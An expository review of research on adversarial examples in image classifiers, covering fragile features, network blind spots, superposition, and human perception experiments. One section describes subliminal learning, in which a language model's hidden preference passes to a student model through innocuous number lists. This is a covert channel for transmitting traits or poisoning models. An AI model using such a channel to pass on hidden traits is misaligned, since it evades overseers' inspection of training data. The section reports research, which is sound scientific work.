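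Similarly, in the invented example, B is right and A wrong on 9.8% of inputs, while A is right and B wrong on 2.1%. A feature can be useful on average and still mislead in particular cases. Zhang and colleagues call patterns that do this natural jammers.

They then used a filter to remove fine detail from the photographs. On photographs that only the ordinary classifier had classified correctly, its accuracy fell from 100% to 23.7%. On those that only the robust classifier had classified correctly, a milder version of the filter raised the ordinary classifier's accuracy from 0% to 31.8%. Selection probably explains part of both effects, because photographs on which two classifiers disagree tend to be borderline cases, and almost any disturbance will flip some of those. But on photographs that both had classified correctly, the ordinary classifier was still right 85.1% of the time after the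 milder filter, so fine detail does seem to matter more where the two disagree.

*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) applies the random-label experiment to five collections of small medical images, including tissue slides and chest X-rays. On the tissue slides, the classifier trained on altered images with random labels scored 59.24%, where guessing would give 11%. On the pneumonia X-rays it scored 81.62%, where guessing would give 50%. Robust features may also have contributed to these scores, because the labels were random and not deterministic.

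Mouton and colleagues' comparison of ordinary with robust training does not have this weakness, and it shows that fragile features can raise scores on ordinary images but lower them on degraded ones. On ordinary test images of tissue, ordinary training scored 88.55% and robust training 76.08%. When the same classifiers were tested on images degraded by blur, noise, compression and changes in contrast, ordinary training scored 24.89% and robust training 45.78%. For retina scans, the scores were 82.90% and 72.60% on ordinary images, and 27.72% and 60.90% on degraded ones. For pneumonia X-rays, however, robust training did not score highest on the degraded images.

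A classifier's accuracy at one hospital therefore does not show whether its fragile features will still predict correctly on images from a different scanner. However, Mouton and colleagues used artificial corruptions and did not test images from an independent source. They also did not train any classifier on degraded images, which might have narrowed the gap. They recommend keeping fragile features where accuracy on familiar images matters most and avoiding them where conditions are likely to change.

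### Why one altered image fools many classifiers

An image altered to fool one classifier often fools others as well, even when they have a different design and learned from different photographs. Accidents of training do not easily explain this, because they should differ from one network to the next. Ilyas and colleagues attribute it to the classifiers' training data coming from the same source. If a faint pattern really does go with the label "gibbon" in photographs, any classifier that learns from photographs is likely to pick it up, and adding the pattern to a picture of a panda will push them all towards the label "gibbon".

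"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" also tests whether network designs that are better at learning a ResNet-50's fragile features are easier to fool with images altered to fool a ResNet-50. It reports training networks of five other designs on a deterministic-label set built with a ResNet-50. A design that scores well on ordinary images after this training must be good at learning the fragile features that the ResNet-50 uses. When trained normally, it should therefore also be easy to fool with the altered images. The five designs followed this pattern, though five is a small number and a correlation can have other causes.

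The link between adversarial examples and useful fragile features has limits. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) built adversarial examples that do not fool other networks and from which a new network learns nothing useful. Li and colleagues found that fragile features were much less useful under training methods that do not use labels.

### What counts as a small change

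To work out what robust training adds, Ilyas and colleagues studied a case simple enough to solve exactly. Each class is a cloud of points with the same shape, one centred at $\mu_*$ and the other at $-\mu_*$:

$$x \sim \mathcal{N}(y \cdot \mu_*, \Sigma_*).$$

The matrix $\Sigma_*$ describes the shape, meaning how much the points vary in each direction. Ordinary training learns the true centre and shape, and classifies a new point by the sign of $x^\top \Sigma_*^{-1} \mu_*$. When the directions vary independently, the weight on each direction is its mean divided by its variance. A direction in which the points hardly vary gets a large weight, because even a small step along it is strong evidence about the class.

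The classifier thus measures distance by the spread of the data. A shift of 0.1 is large in a direction where the standard deviation is 0.05 and trivial where it is 1. The opponent's limit works like a ruler, which counts 0.1 as the same length in every direction. Ilyas and colleagues prove that the classifier's vulnerability comes from the mismatch between the two measures. If the opponent pays a price $C$ for the size of a change, the extra error that the opponent can cause is

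$$\mathrm{tr}\Big[\big(I + (C\,\Sigma_* - I)^{-1}\big)^2\Big] - d,$$

where $d$ is the number of directions. For a fixed total variance, this is smallest when the cloud is perfectly round, so that the data's measure and the ruler agree.

Robust training finds the same centres but a different shape. For small limits on the opponent, the shape it learns is

$$\Sigma_r = \tfrac{1}{2}\Sigma_* + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} I + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\Sigma_* + \tfrac{1}{4}\Sigma_*^2},$$

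where $\lambda$ gets smaller as the opponent gets stronger. When $\lambda$ is very large, $\Sigma_r$ is just the true shape. As it shrinks, the formula adds variance in every direction, and the proportional increase is largest where there was little to begin with. Take B from the example, with mean 0.1 and variance 0.0025, and a second feature with mean 1 and variance 1. Ordinary training gives them weights of 40 and 1. With $\lambda = 25$, the learned variances are about 0.051 and 1.08, and the weights become 1.9 and 0.93. The robust classifier treats B as about twenty times noisier than it is.

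The data do not support that extra noise, so Ilyas and colleagues describe robust training as imposing a prior, an assumption made before looking at the data. Here, the assumption is that a change of a given size matters equally in every direction. Imposing this prior does not always reduce accuracy. They also describe a case with two features where some classifier is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, and ordinary training finds one that is accurate but fragile.

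Ilyas and colleagues call adversarial examples a human phenomenon because people supply the assumption about which changes are small. According to the forum post *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, a fine pattern that people overlook is "fair game" for telling classes apart if the only goal is accuracy on images of the usual kind. Ilyas and colleagues also conclude that as long as a classifier uses such features, an explanation of its answers can't be both faithful to the classifier and meaningful to people, so getting both requires building human assumptions into the training.

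The claim confuses a standard that people choose with one based on human perception. People choose the limit on how much an attacker may change an image, but they can base it on something like the precision of a camera. Blur, noise and compression also affect images without anyone choosing them, and in the medical experiments they harmed ordinary classifiers far more than robust ones on most of the image collections. A feature that stops predicting when a scanner is slightly out of focus is defective even if accuracy is the only standard. The claim is more convincing for images that come from the same source as the training images and that nobody has tampered with. On those images the fragile features raise accuracy, and the remaining objection is that people can't see them.

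## Whether fragile features lie in the data or in the network

A fragile pattern can raise a classifier's accuracy on new photographs and still depend partly on the classifier. Early critics thought such patterns were random noise that a network had happened to pick up, while Ilyas and colleagues thought they were real regularities in the photographs. In 2020 Buckner suggested that some of them might be artefacts, by which he meant repeatable patterns that arise when an instrument interacts with the world. An artefact in this sense is neither noise nor a property of the thing under study.

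### Artefacts and how to detect them

The Doppler effect is one of Buckner's examples. A train's horn sounds a constant note, but its pitch seems to drop as the train goes by because the train's motion bunches up the sound waves in front of it and stretches them out behind. A naive listener might conclude that the horn changed its note, while someone who understands the effect can calculate the train's speed from the change in pitch. Weather forecasters estimate the speed of an approaching storm in much the same way.

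The Gibbs phenomenon in signal processing is another example. Engineers often approximate a signal by adding up smooth waves. Where the signal jumps from one level to another, the sum overshoots the new level by about 9% of the jump, and adding more waves narrows the overshoot but never removes it. The overshoot shows where the jump is but gives the wrong value for the signal just beside it. Software that counts heartbeats in an electrical recording might benefit from using the overshoot, but software that reads the heart's voltage to set a pacemaker could make a serious mistake by relying on it. Whether an artefact is good evidence therefore depends on the purpose, and Buckner recommends treating artefacts with suspicion until researchers know where they come from.

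Neural networks produce artefacts too. Early image-generating networks left faint checkerboard patterns in their pictures. Researchers traced the patterns to the step size in the operation that enlarges the image, and could then predict and reduce them.

Buckner had no such theory for the fragile patterns in classifiers, so he proposed a test that doesn't need one. Sociologists call it triangulation. They rarely have a single method they fully trust, so they ask the same question in several ways and put more trust in an answer they get repeatedly. Researchers could likewise train many kinds of network, with different settings, on the same data. A pattern that appears in all of them is less likely to be an artefact. But Buckner saw that researchers who don't know which settings produce which artefacts don't know what to vary. If the step size causes the checkerboard, for example, every network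 with that step size will have it.

### Blind spots of a single network

The easiest thing to vary is the set of random numbers from which a network's weights start. When an ordinary attack alters a photograph of a dog until a network labels it "plane", the change may make the picture slightly bluer, because planes usually appear against the sky. That change carries real information about planes. Nakkiran wanted alterations that carried none. He trained one network to attack and ten more of the same design from different starting weights. He then changed each image $x$ in small steps to reduce

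$$L(f, x, y_{\text{target}}) + \mathbb{E}_i\big[L(f_i, x, y)\big],$$

where $L(f, x, y)$ is the error of network $f$ on image $x$ if the label is $y$. The first term falls as the attacked network $f$ moves towards the wrong label. The second stays low only if the other ten networks $f_i$ still give the right one.

Nakkiran's altered images fooled the attacked network 98.6% of the time, almost as often as images from an ordinary attack (99.6%). On a new network of the same design, trained from a different starting point, they produced the intended wrong label only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for the ordinary attack. Nakkiran then repeated the deterministic-label experiment, in which the altered images of each class are labeled as the next class in the list, so that every altered cat is labeled "deer". A network trained on ordinary altered images classified 23.7% of unaltered photographs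 correctly. A network trained on his images classified only 2.5% correctly and gave the shifted label to 75.9%, so it had learned almost entirely from the visible content.

Nakkiran also showed one way blind spots can arise. He made images that were all black or all white, with a little pixel noise, and gave 10% of them the wrong label. The task has an obvious solution that is robust to changes of up to 0.9 on a scale where black is $-1$ and white is $+1$. He trained a network until it fitted 99.9% of its 10,000 training images, including the mislabelled ones. A change of 0.01 was then enough to flip its answer on almost every test image. A network trained for only one pass through the images was robust. The fragility came from memorising mislabelled images, because the black and white images contain no faint pattern to learn.

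Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They added that Nakkiran's images fit the link they had found between fooling other networks and being useful for training them, since his images do neither. Their reply seems fair, but Nakkiran also criticised their definition of a non-robust feature. He pointed out that for any robust feature, one can define a fragile one that takes the same values on every natural photograph and differs only on altered ones. Measurements on natural photographs can't distinguish the two, so whether a fragile feature is "in the data" depends partly on which functions a network can compute.

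Crawford and colleagues turned Nakkiran's contrast into a measurement. For each attacked network they trained four more from different starting weights and averaged their outputs, which gives a set of probabilities $\tilde f(x)$ for each image. They then compared the original image $x$ with the altered image $x'$:

$$JS_\Delta = \frac{JS\big(\tilde f(x)\,\|\,\tilde f(x')\big)}{\rho}.$$

$JS$ is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, and $\rho$ is its average value for pairs of ordinary photographs from the two classes. A score near 1 means that the alteration changed the other networks' outputs about as much as swapping a cat for a deer would. A score near 0 means that it hardly changed them, and Crawford and colleagues call such an image an adversarial bug.

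When the attack could change each pixel by at most 1 brightness level out of 255, about 64% of the successful alterations scored below 0.1. The share fell to 40% at 3 levels, 14.5% at 5 and 0.2% at 8. Exploiting a blind spot takes smaller changes, but attacks that can make large enough changes mostly alter features that other networks share.

Crawford and colleagues also flipped, cropped, slightly rotated and recoloured the altered images. Images from an ordinary attack kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time. Images made by Nakkiran's method kept it 3.9% of the time, and 85.7% went back to the correct label. The training had included the same flips and crops, so a network's response to a real pattern should not change under them.

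Sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that looks for weights that still work after small changes to them, provides further evidence that the two weaknesses are different. At 1 brightness level, it cut the share of alterations scoring below 0.1 from 64% to 28%. The average total change an attacker needed to alter the shared features stayed at 0.38, whereas robust training raised it to 1.61. Researchers can therefore remove many blind spots while leaving the fragile features as fragile as before. Crawford and colleagues suspect that the two kinds of example lie on a continuum, with many mixed cases.

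A low score on this measure is good evidence that an alteration exploits a quirk of one network. A high score is weaker evidence that the pattern lies in the photographs, because the comparison networks have the same design, training data and training procedure as the attacked network. An artefact of that design, such as the checkerboard, would also score high.

### Changing the way networks learn

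Li and colleagues varied the training method instead. Ordinary classifiers learn from labelled images, but they trained networks on unlabelled images in three ways: to give similar outputs for two altered copies of the same picture, to fill in hidden patches, or to remove added noise. They then used labels to fit a simple classifier to what the network had learned.

They trained all four methods on images filtered to keep only the features that an ordinary or a robust classifier used. For each method, they divided its accuracy on ordinary test photographs by the accuracy it reached after training on natural images, then took the lowest of the four ratios. On CIFAR-10, this ratio was 0.307 for non-robust features and 0.791 for robust ones. The gap was wider on Tiny-ImageNet, a larger collection. With labelled training alone, the figures from the 2019 experiments were almost the same, at 0.823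 and 0.854.

Alterations that fooled one label-trained network usually fooled label-trained networks of other designs, but mostly failed on networks of the same design trained by a different method. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are "paradigm-wise shortcuts" (a paradigm is a way of training) rather than real features. In their view, a truly useful feature should help under many ways of learning, as the features that people use do.

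That conclusion goes further than the experiment supports. The images in the non-robust set look like the random photographs the filtering started from, so their visible content has nothing to do with their labels. A network that learns without labels will mostly learn that content, so its low score may show that the fragile patterns are faint rather than absent from natural photographs. The criterion is also too strict, because a feature can be useful for only one task and still be evidence. The colour of litmus paper, for example, is evidence of acidity even though it is useful for almost nothing else.

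Another of Li and colleagues' results supports their case better. They also extracted non-robust features from the networks trained without labels, and those features did not carry over to other methods either. Each way of learning seems to pick out its own fragile patterns. The photographs may contain all of them, but which ones a network finds depends heavily on how it learned.

### Storing more features than there is room for

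Goodfellow and colleagues showed how tiny changes to many pixels add up. A recent explanation traces a network's sensitivity to these changes to the way it stores features. ResNet-18, a common image classifier, computes its scores for the 1,000 ImageNet classes from only 512 numbers, too few to give each feature its own. A network can instead give each feature a direction in the space of those numbers and let the directions overlap slightly, so that it represents more features than it has dimensions. Researchers call this superposition.

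The overlap has a cost. Let feature $i$ have direction $v_i$ (of length 1) and strength $a_i$, so that the network's numbers are $h = \sum_i a_i v_i$. Reading off feature $j$ gives

$$v_j^\top h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(v_j^\top v_i).$$

The first term is the feature's own strength, and the sum is interference from all the others. Suppose that 1,000 features each overlap with "wheel" by 0.05, some positively and some negatively. If five of them are fully present in an ordinary photograph, they add at most 0.25 to the wheel reading. An attacker who changes each of the 1,000 by just 0.02, in whichever direction increases the wheel reading, adds $1{,}000 \times 0.02 \times 0.05 = 1$, as much as a real wheel would.

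Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) tested whether overlap between features makes a network vulnerable in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. They used a simple setting where they could calculate the best attack in advance. Each input held a group of numbers for every class, and the right answer was the class with the largest total. The network had to squeeze the input into fewer numbers than there were classes, which made the classes overlap. The attacks that a standard search found pointed in almost exactly the direction calculated from the overlaps, with a similarity between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 means the same direction and 0 an unrelated one. When the network had as many numbers as classes, all 1,000 attacks failed.

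They then varied how the inputs were correlated. When the inputs were independent, each network arranged its features differently, and an attack on one network worked on another only 5% of the time. When the inputs rose and fell together in a fixed order, networks with different starting weights arrived at nearly the same arrangement, and 98% of attacks transferred.

In real image classifiers, the effect depends on how little room the network has to represent the classes. Stevinson and colleagues added a narrow layer just before the output of networks trained on CIFAR-10. An attack that made a network classify a truck as a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". When the narrow layer had two numbers to represent ten classes, the overlaps between class directions predicted these side effects well, with a correlation of 0.89, although this network classified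 only 58.7% of test images correctly. With ten numbers, the correlation was 0.16. In networks without the narrow layer, strong pressure towards small weights during training raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79. Arora et al. (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, note that these measurements concern the class directions in the last layer and not the features inside the network. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples, and that other causes exist.

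Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial vulnerability. In small networks that compressed 100 features into 20 numbers, more superposition went with more vulnerability, and robust training reduced both. For ResNet-18 they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that approximates a layer's numbers using a few features at a time. It rebuilt the layers of robust versions more accurately, which they take as a sign of less superposition. Strong attacks also made 2.8 times as many features active in the last stage of the network. But they had no way to change superposition directly in a real network, so the ResNet-18 results can't show how much of the vulnerability it causes. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) found that robust training does not always reduce superposition. When the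 task is simple and the network has plenty of capacity, a robustly trained network may store more features.

Superposition and the idea that fragile features are useful can both be true, despite the title of Gorton and Lewis's paper. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) combines them. Elimadi gave a small network 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, which stood in for non-robust features. Robust training made the network drop exactly the 70 weak ones, so it had fewer features to store. The set-up almost guaranteed this, because the attack he allowed was several times larger than the largest value a weak feature could take. Still, the experiment shows how the two accounts can be compatible, since a photograph contains many faint but useful patterns, and a network that stores them all has to let them overlap.

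The accounts disagree about what it proves when an attack transfers between networks. In the experiment by Stevinson and colleagues, each input number is evidence for its own class, and no faint pattern predicts a different one. Yet attacks that exploit only overlaps in how networks store the data can work on nearly every network trained on that data. The effect is an artefact in Buckner's sense, since it is regular, repeatable and due to the method of storage. Triangulation across networks would miss it. An attack's success on many networks is therefore not enough to show that the added pattern carries any information about planes or deer.

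The deterministic-label experiment is harder to explain this way, because a network trained on the altered images classified unaltered photographs correctly. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the alterations contain interfering mixtures of features that are each useful, though they did not test this. If they are right, overlaps in the first network determined which features were mixed, and the second network succeeded because those features also occur in real photographs.

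### A preference hidden in numbers

The second network might instead have inherited something from the first that the photographs do not contain. Experiments on language models show that this can happen. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2025. Researchers instruct one model, the teacher, to love cats, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains something other than numbers. Then they train a second model, the student, on the remaining answers and ask it for its favourite animal. The student often answers "cat", although it was trained only on lists like "412, 533, 654".

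Cloud and colleagues explained this with a theory that assumes teacher and student start from the same weights. Under certain conditions, training the student to reproduce the teacher's outputs on any subject moves the student's weights in the direction the teacher's weights moved. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that the shared starting weights are required, because training on a pattern in the numbers can give the student a preference only if its internal structure links the two as the teacher's does.

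That requirement now looks too strong. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many teachers and students from small language models whose origins they knew or controlled. They counted a run as a clear success if the student favoured the teacher's animal more than every control student did.

| Teacher and student | Clear successes | Median gain in those runs |
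|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different designs | 14% | 2.5 points |

Even the small effects in the lower rows occurred far more often than chance would produce. Transfer therefore does not require a shared start, but it is much weaker without one. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports a similar gap for larger models. After training on a million number lists from a Qwen model, a student from the same model named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers. A student from a different family, Llama, did so in a few percent, up from none in 1,000 answers before training. According to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), the signal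 depends mostly on parts of the preference's internal direction that are specific to one model.

Some of the signal lies in how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues made up new lists in which each number appeared as often as in the teacher's answers but in no meaningful order. Students of one model family still acquired 40% to 92% of the preference, and students of another 5% to 36%. They also tried showing the student the probability that the teacher gives to every possible next word. Pairs from the same model then had no consistent advantage, but much of the effect disappeared when the researchers left animal names out of the comparison, so this set-up is a poor example of a preference passing through meaningless data.

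Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it vanished when they trained all of a model's weights instead of a small add-on (LoRA), but Tang and colleagues found it in a small model when they trained all the weights. Nief and colleagues also found that the effect depended on the instructions that open a conversation. In one case, a student model trained and tested with the same opening instructions answered "wolf" 50.4% of the time. When the test left the instructions out, it answered "wolf" 12.9% of the time, compared with 8.9% without the training.

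The lists are evidence about the teacher, not about cats, because a preference for cats does not make any number more common in the world. As with the Doppler effect, someone who understands where the pattern comes from can use it. A researcher with the lists and a copy of the starting model could train the copy on the lists, ask it about animals, and learn what instructions the teacher had been given.

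The image experiments also worked between networks of different designs, where inheritance through number lists was weak. This difference favours the view that the second network in the image experiments learned something about photographs, but it is only suggestive, since lists of numbers and altered photographs differ in many ways.

### What fragile features are evidence of

Some fragile features seem to respond to the animal in the picture. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* trained networks on deterministic-label images and tested them on photographs rebuilt to keep only what a robust classifier uses. Fragile patterns unrelated to the visible animal should not help on these photographs. With nine ImageNet classes, the networks scored between 21.8% and 24.4%, compared with the paper's estimate of about 11% for guessing. On CIFAR-10 they scored between 11.1% and 14.3%, slightly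 above the 10% expected from guessing.

These scores are the paper's evidence for its claim that many fragile features are tied to visible things, such as a cat's whiskers or a dog's nose. The rebuilt photographs were probably not as free of fragile features as this reasoning requires, because Crawford and colleagues found such features in images made the same way. But they explain this much as the paper would, saying that robust features are partly made up of many fragile ones, so no filter separates the two completely.

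A faint trace of whiskers is evidence that an animal is a cat, even if people wouldn't notice it unaided and an attacker could fake it. Alterations that fool one network and stop working after a slight crop give no evidence of what the animal is. Patterns that fool many networks are harder to classify, because a successful attack can't show whether they come from the photographs or from the way similar networks represent them. Researchers have to test whether such a pattern predicts the labels of unaltered photographs, using a network with different starting weights.

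A pattern that passes this check may still come from the camera or the file format, in which case it is evidence of a cat only in pictures made the same way. To find out, researchers would have to test the pattern on pictures from different equipment. The medical experiments with blur and noise suggest that many fragile features would fail this test.

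## Experiments on whether people perceive the same features

Most writing on adversarial examples assumes that people do not respond to the fragile patterns that fool networks. Buckner defines an adversarial attack as one that changes a machine's answer but not a person's. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, reject that definition because it makes adversarial examples for people impossible by definition. They count any input designed to cause a mistake as adversarial, and they tested whether alterations designed to fool networks also push people's answers the same way.

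### Photographs shown for 63 milliseconds

In one experiment, 38 people sorted photographs into one of two classes: cat or dog, spider or snake, broccoli or cabbage. Each photograph appeared for about 63 milliseconds, followed by a burst of random patterns. People make mistakes at that speed even on ordinary photographs, so a weak influence on their choices could be detected.

Elsayed and colleagues designed the alterations to fool ten networks at once. They first gave each network a layer that blurs images roughly as the eye does. The alterations changed pixels by up to 32 brightness levels out of 255. People could see the changes, but with unlimited time they generally still named the original class. As a control, the researchers turned each alteration upside down before adding it, so that it disturbed the photograph about as much but no longer lined up with it. The control almost never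 changed the answers of two networks that were not used in the design.

People made more mistakes when the alteration was the right way up. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), which presents the same data again, reports that the error rate rose by 4 to 9 percentage points, with an effect size of 0.66 (Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the spread of the scores). Part of the effect may come from the alteration covering up whatever distinguishes a cat from a dog. Veerabadran and colleagues gave 50 other people unlimited time on the cats and dogs, and the error rate was still 13.5% with the alteration and 8.9% with the control.

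The better evidence comes from trials in which neither answer was correct. For example, people might see an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". They chose the targeted class more than half the time for all three pairs of classes. Hiding part of the aeroplane would not explain this result, because it would not make the aeroplane look more like a dog than a cat.

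### Two versions of the same photograph

Veerabadran and colleagues then removed the time limit and made the changes much smaller, between 2 and 16 brightness levels. In each of three experiments, about 390 people saw two altered versions of one photograph side by side and chose, for example, the more "cat-like" one. In one design, the researchers altered one version of a cat photograph to raise a group of networks' score for "cat" and the other to lower it. In another, one version had an alteration towards "cat" and the other had the mirror image of that alteration.

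The last design is the most informative. Participants might see two versions of the same omelette picture, one altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". Some blocks of trials asked which version was more cat-like, and others asked which was more truck-like. Someone who simply preferred the cleaner picture would choose the same one both times. Instead, people's answers shifted with the question in the direction the networks predicted.

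In all three experiments, people agreed with the networks more often than chance, by about 3 to 7 percentage points. At the smallest change, the effect size was about 0.2, and in the omelette design people chose the version that the alteration favoured on 52% of trials. A network not used to design the alterations chose that version on 85.3%. If the alteration decided some choices and the rest were random guesses, it decided about 4% of people's choices and 71% of the network's. People made few errors when naming what was in a single altered photograph, even when the alteration was 16 levels.

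The alterations that influence people seem to involve shape. In a further experiment with 396 people, Veerabadran and colleagues compared alterations from convolutional networks, which combine information from small neighbourhoods of an image, with alterations from self-attention networks, which can relate distant parts directly. People preferred the self-attention versions as examples of the target class, with an effect size of 0.91. Those versions also contained more edges, and people tended to choose the version with stronger edges, although the correlation was only 0.16. This fits the suggestion that some fragile features are faint traces of visible parts such as whiskers.

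These results cover only some kinds of alteration. Veerabadran and colleagues designed theirs to fool six networks at once and to survive rotation and rescaling. Alterations that exploit a flaw in a single network, like Nakkiran's, would probably not have met these requirements, and there is little reason to expect people to respond to them.

### Guessing what a machine answered

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) asked people to guess how a machine had labelled pictures, after telling them that its answers were sometimes surprising. They ran eight experiments, most with 200 people each. Four used 48 patterns that a computer had evolved until AlexNet, an early image classifier, labelled them as familiar objects. For example, it labelled one golden blob a "bagel". They reported that between 81% and 98% of people agreed with the machine more often than guessing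 would predict.

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) challenged this measure in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* With 48 labels, a person who matched the machine on only two of 48 pictures counted as agreeing with it, and 45% of blindfolded people would have met this threshold. They recalculated agreement as the average share of pictures on which people and the machine gave the same answer.

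| Task | Options | Expected from guessing | Average agreement | People above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved patterns: machine's label or a random one | 2 | 50% | 74.2% | 98% |
| Evolved patterns: machine's first or second choice | 2 | 50% | 61.6% | 91% |
| Evolved patterns: guess the machine's label | 48 | 2.1% | 10.1% | 88% |
| Evolved patterns: "What is this?" | 48 | 2.1% | 10.0% | 90% |
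| Images resembling television static | 8 | 12.5% | 29.0% | 81% |
| Altered handwritten digits | 9 | 11.1% | 16.0% | 89% |
| Photographs with a small altered patch | 2 | 50% | 73.5% | 87% |
| Objects with an altered surface | 2 | 50% | 59.6% | 83% |

Both columns are correct, but they measure different things. Agreement between people and the machine was widespread but mostly slight. In the two experiments with 48 labels, none of the 335 people matched the machine on at least half the pictures.

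Dujmović and colleagues then ran five experiments of their own, with about 200 people in each. In one, they replaced the random alternatives with labels that shared an obvious visual feature with the picture. For example, AlexNet labelled a glowing orange curve "volcano", and the other options were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". People agreed with AlexNet 28.5% of the time, compared with 49.8% when the alternatives were random and 25% expected from guessing. The researchers chose the alternatives by eye, which made the test severe, but AlexNet had the same alternatives among its 1,000 labels and was more than 99% confident in its choice.

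The results also depended on which images were tested. When Dujmović and colleagues generated new static-like images to fool two networks, people matched the networks' labels no better than chance on any of them. They also tested evolved patterns that at least nine of ten networks labelled the same way, and people's agreement with the networks fell slightly below chance when the alternatives looked similar. So a pattern that fools many networks may not look to people like the object the networks name.

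Zhou and Firestone offer an explanation for the agreement they found. A person can say that a cloud looks like a dog without thinking that it is a dog. A classifier has to pick one label from its list and cannot make that distinction, so "bagel" might only mean that the picture looks more like a bagel than like anything else on the list. On this reading, the network responds to a resemblance that people can also see, and errs by labeling the picture as the thing it resembles.

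That works well for the golden blob, but less well for small changes to photographs. Even when Veerabadran and colleagues asked people directly which picture looked more like a cat, their answers agreed with the network's far less strongly than another network's did. Zhou and Firestone themselves doubt that anyone could see a gibbon in the altered panda. They suggest that the limits of eyes and monitors may explain this, since many such alterations are too small to change any pixel on a screen. Dujmović and colleagues reply that eyesight can't be the main explanation, because networks also fail after changes to an object's colour or pose, which people see easily and ignore.

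Correctly guessing a machine's label shows that a person can connect something in the picture with the label after reading it. Zhou and Firestone accept that people would probably not have come up with most of the labels unprompted, and that the task may draw on reasoning more than on perception. A correct guess also does not show that the person and the network used the same feature. Someone might choose "bagel" because of the golden colour, while the network responded to a fine texture. To find out, researchers would have to change the colour and the texture separately and see whose answers changed, which neither team did.

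### Comparing where people look with what moves a network

*Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) compares which parts of a photograph matter to people and to 84 networks. The maps for people came from an online game in which players uncover the parts of a photograph that matter most for recognising it. The maps for each network show how much a slight change to each pixel would change its answer. The paper correlates the two kinds of map and divides the result by the agreement between groups of players, so 100% would mean that a network agreed with people as well as people agreed with each other.

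The network that best matched people reached 38%. The most accurate network, which got 85.8% of ImageNet photographs right, reached 22%, the same as a network that got 63% right. Half the networks matched people no better than a single average map, which mostly marks the middle of the picture. Fel and colleagues also gave 199 people 550 milliseconds to decide whether a partly hidden photograph showed an animal. More accurate networks again tended to be less like people in how their accuracy grew as more of the photograph became visible.

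Higher accuracy does not require this divergence. When Fel and colleagues trained a network to match the players' maps as well as the labels, its agreement with the maps rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, and its accuracy improved by 4%. Most attempts to train networks to use the same parts of an image as people have had worse results, though the test photographs here came from the same collection as the training photographs.

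Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) extended the comparison to hundreds of networks in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*. Agreement with people rose with accuracy up to a point, then fell as networks began to rely on features such as background textures and watermarks. The network that agreed best with people had been trained to resist adversarial attacks, which suggests that removing fragile features leaves features closer to those people use. However, the 2022 comparison included 13 networks trained for robustness to noise or attacks, and none of them agreed best with people. The two studies also share two researchers and use the same kind of human maps, so they are not independent evidence.

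Agreement looks much higher in *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tracked the eyes of 49 people as they described 200 photographs or said what a person in the photograph was paying attention to. They also trained four networks to write captions and recorded how much weight each gave to each region of the image. For the two networks that produced text with an older design (LSTM), agreement with people was 81% to 89% of the agreement between one person and another. For the two that used the now standard transformer design, it was 47% to 74%. Two much larger pretrained models, Molmo and Qwen3.5, scored about as well as the best of the four.

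These percentages overstate how closely the networks match people, partly because the correlation between two people's eye movements was only about 0.25 to 0.27. The LSTM networks also spread their weight almost evenly over all 196 regions, whereas people concentrated on the equivalent of 18 to 26. The score depends only on how the regions rank, so nearly even weights can still score well. For the description task, a simple formula that marks visually distinctive regions did as well as the best network.

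*EVA* (2026) studies networks that take in an image through a series of glances. Stronger features make these networks more accurate, but the networks then need fewer informative glances, and the sequence of glances looks less like human gaze. The paper calls this an "alignment tax". Adjusting how the network samples the image restored much of the similarity to human gaze with little loss of accuracy.

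All these maps show which regions matter, but not which features in those regions. If a person recognises a cat by its eyes and a network uses a faint texture in the fur around them, their maps will match almost perfectly. Because a fragile feature can sit in exactly the region that people care about, agreement between maps is weak evidence that people and networks use the same feature.

### Small changes that do change people's answers

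People also rely on features that a small change can break. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) compared image changes designed on ordinary networks with changes designed on networks trained to resist attack. Those designed on ordinary networks hardly affected which category people reported. Those designed on the robust networks, at ten times the size these networks had been trained to resist, changed about 90% of people's reports, though they were still much smaller than the typical difference between two natural photographs. An attacker limited only by that measure of size could therefore break many of the features people use.

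People may not have been mistaken in those cases. If nine people in ten no longer see the original object, the picture may no longer show it. *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations* (2021) gives the example of a faint line drawing of a parachute laid over a photograph. The drawing is a small change by the usual measures, but people can see the parachute, so a classifier meant to match human vision should respond to it.

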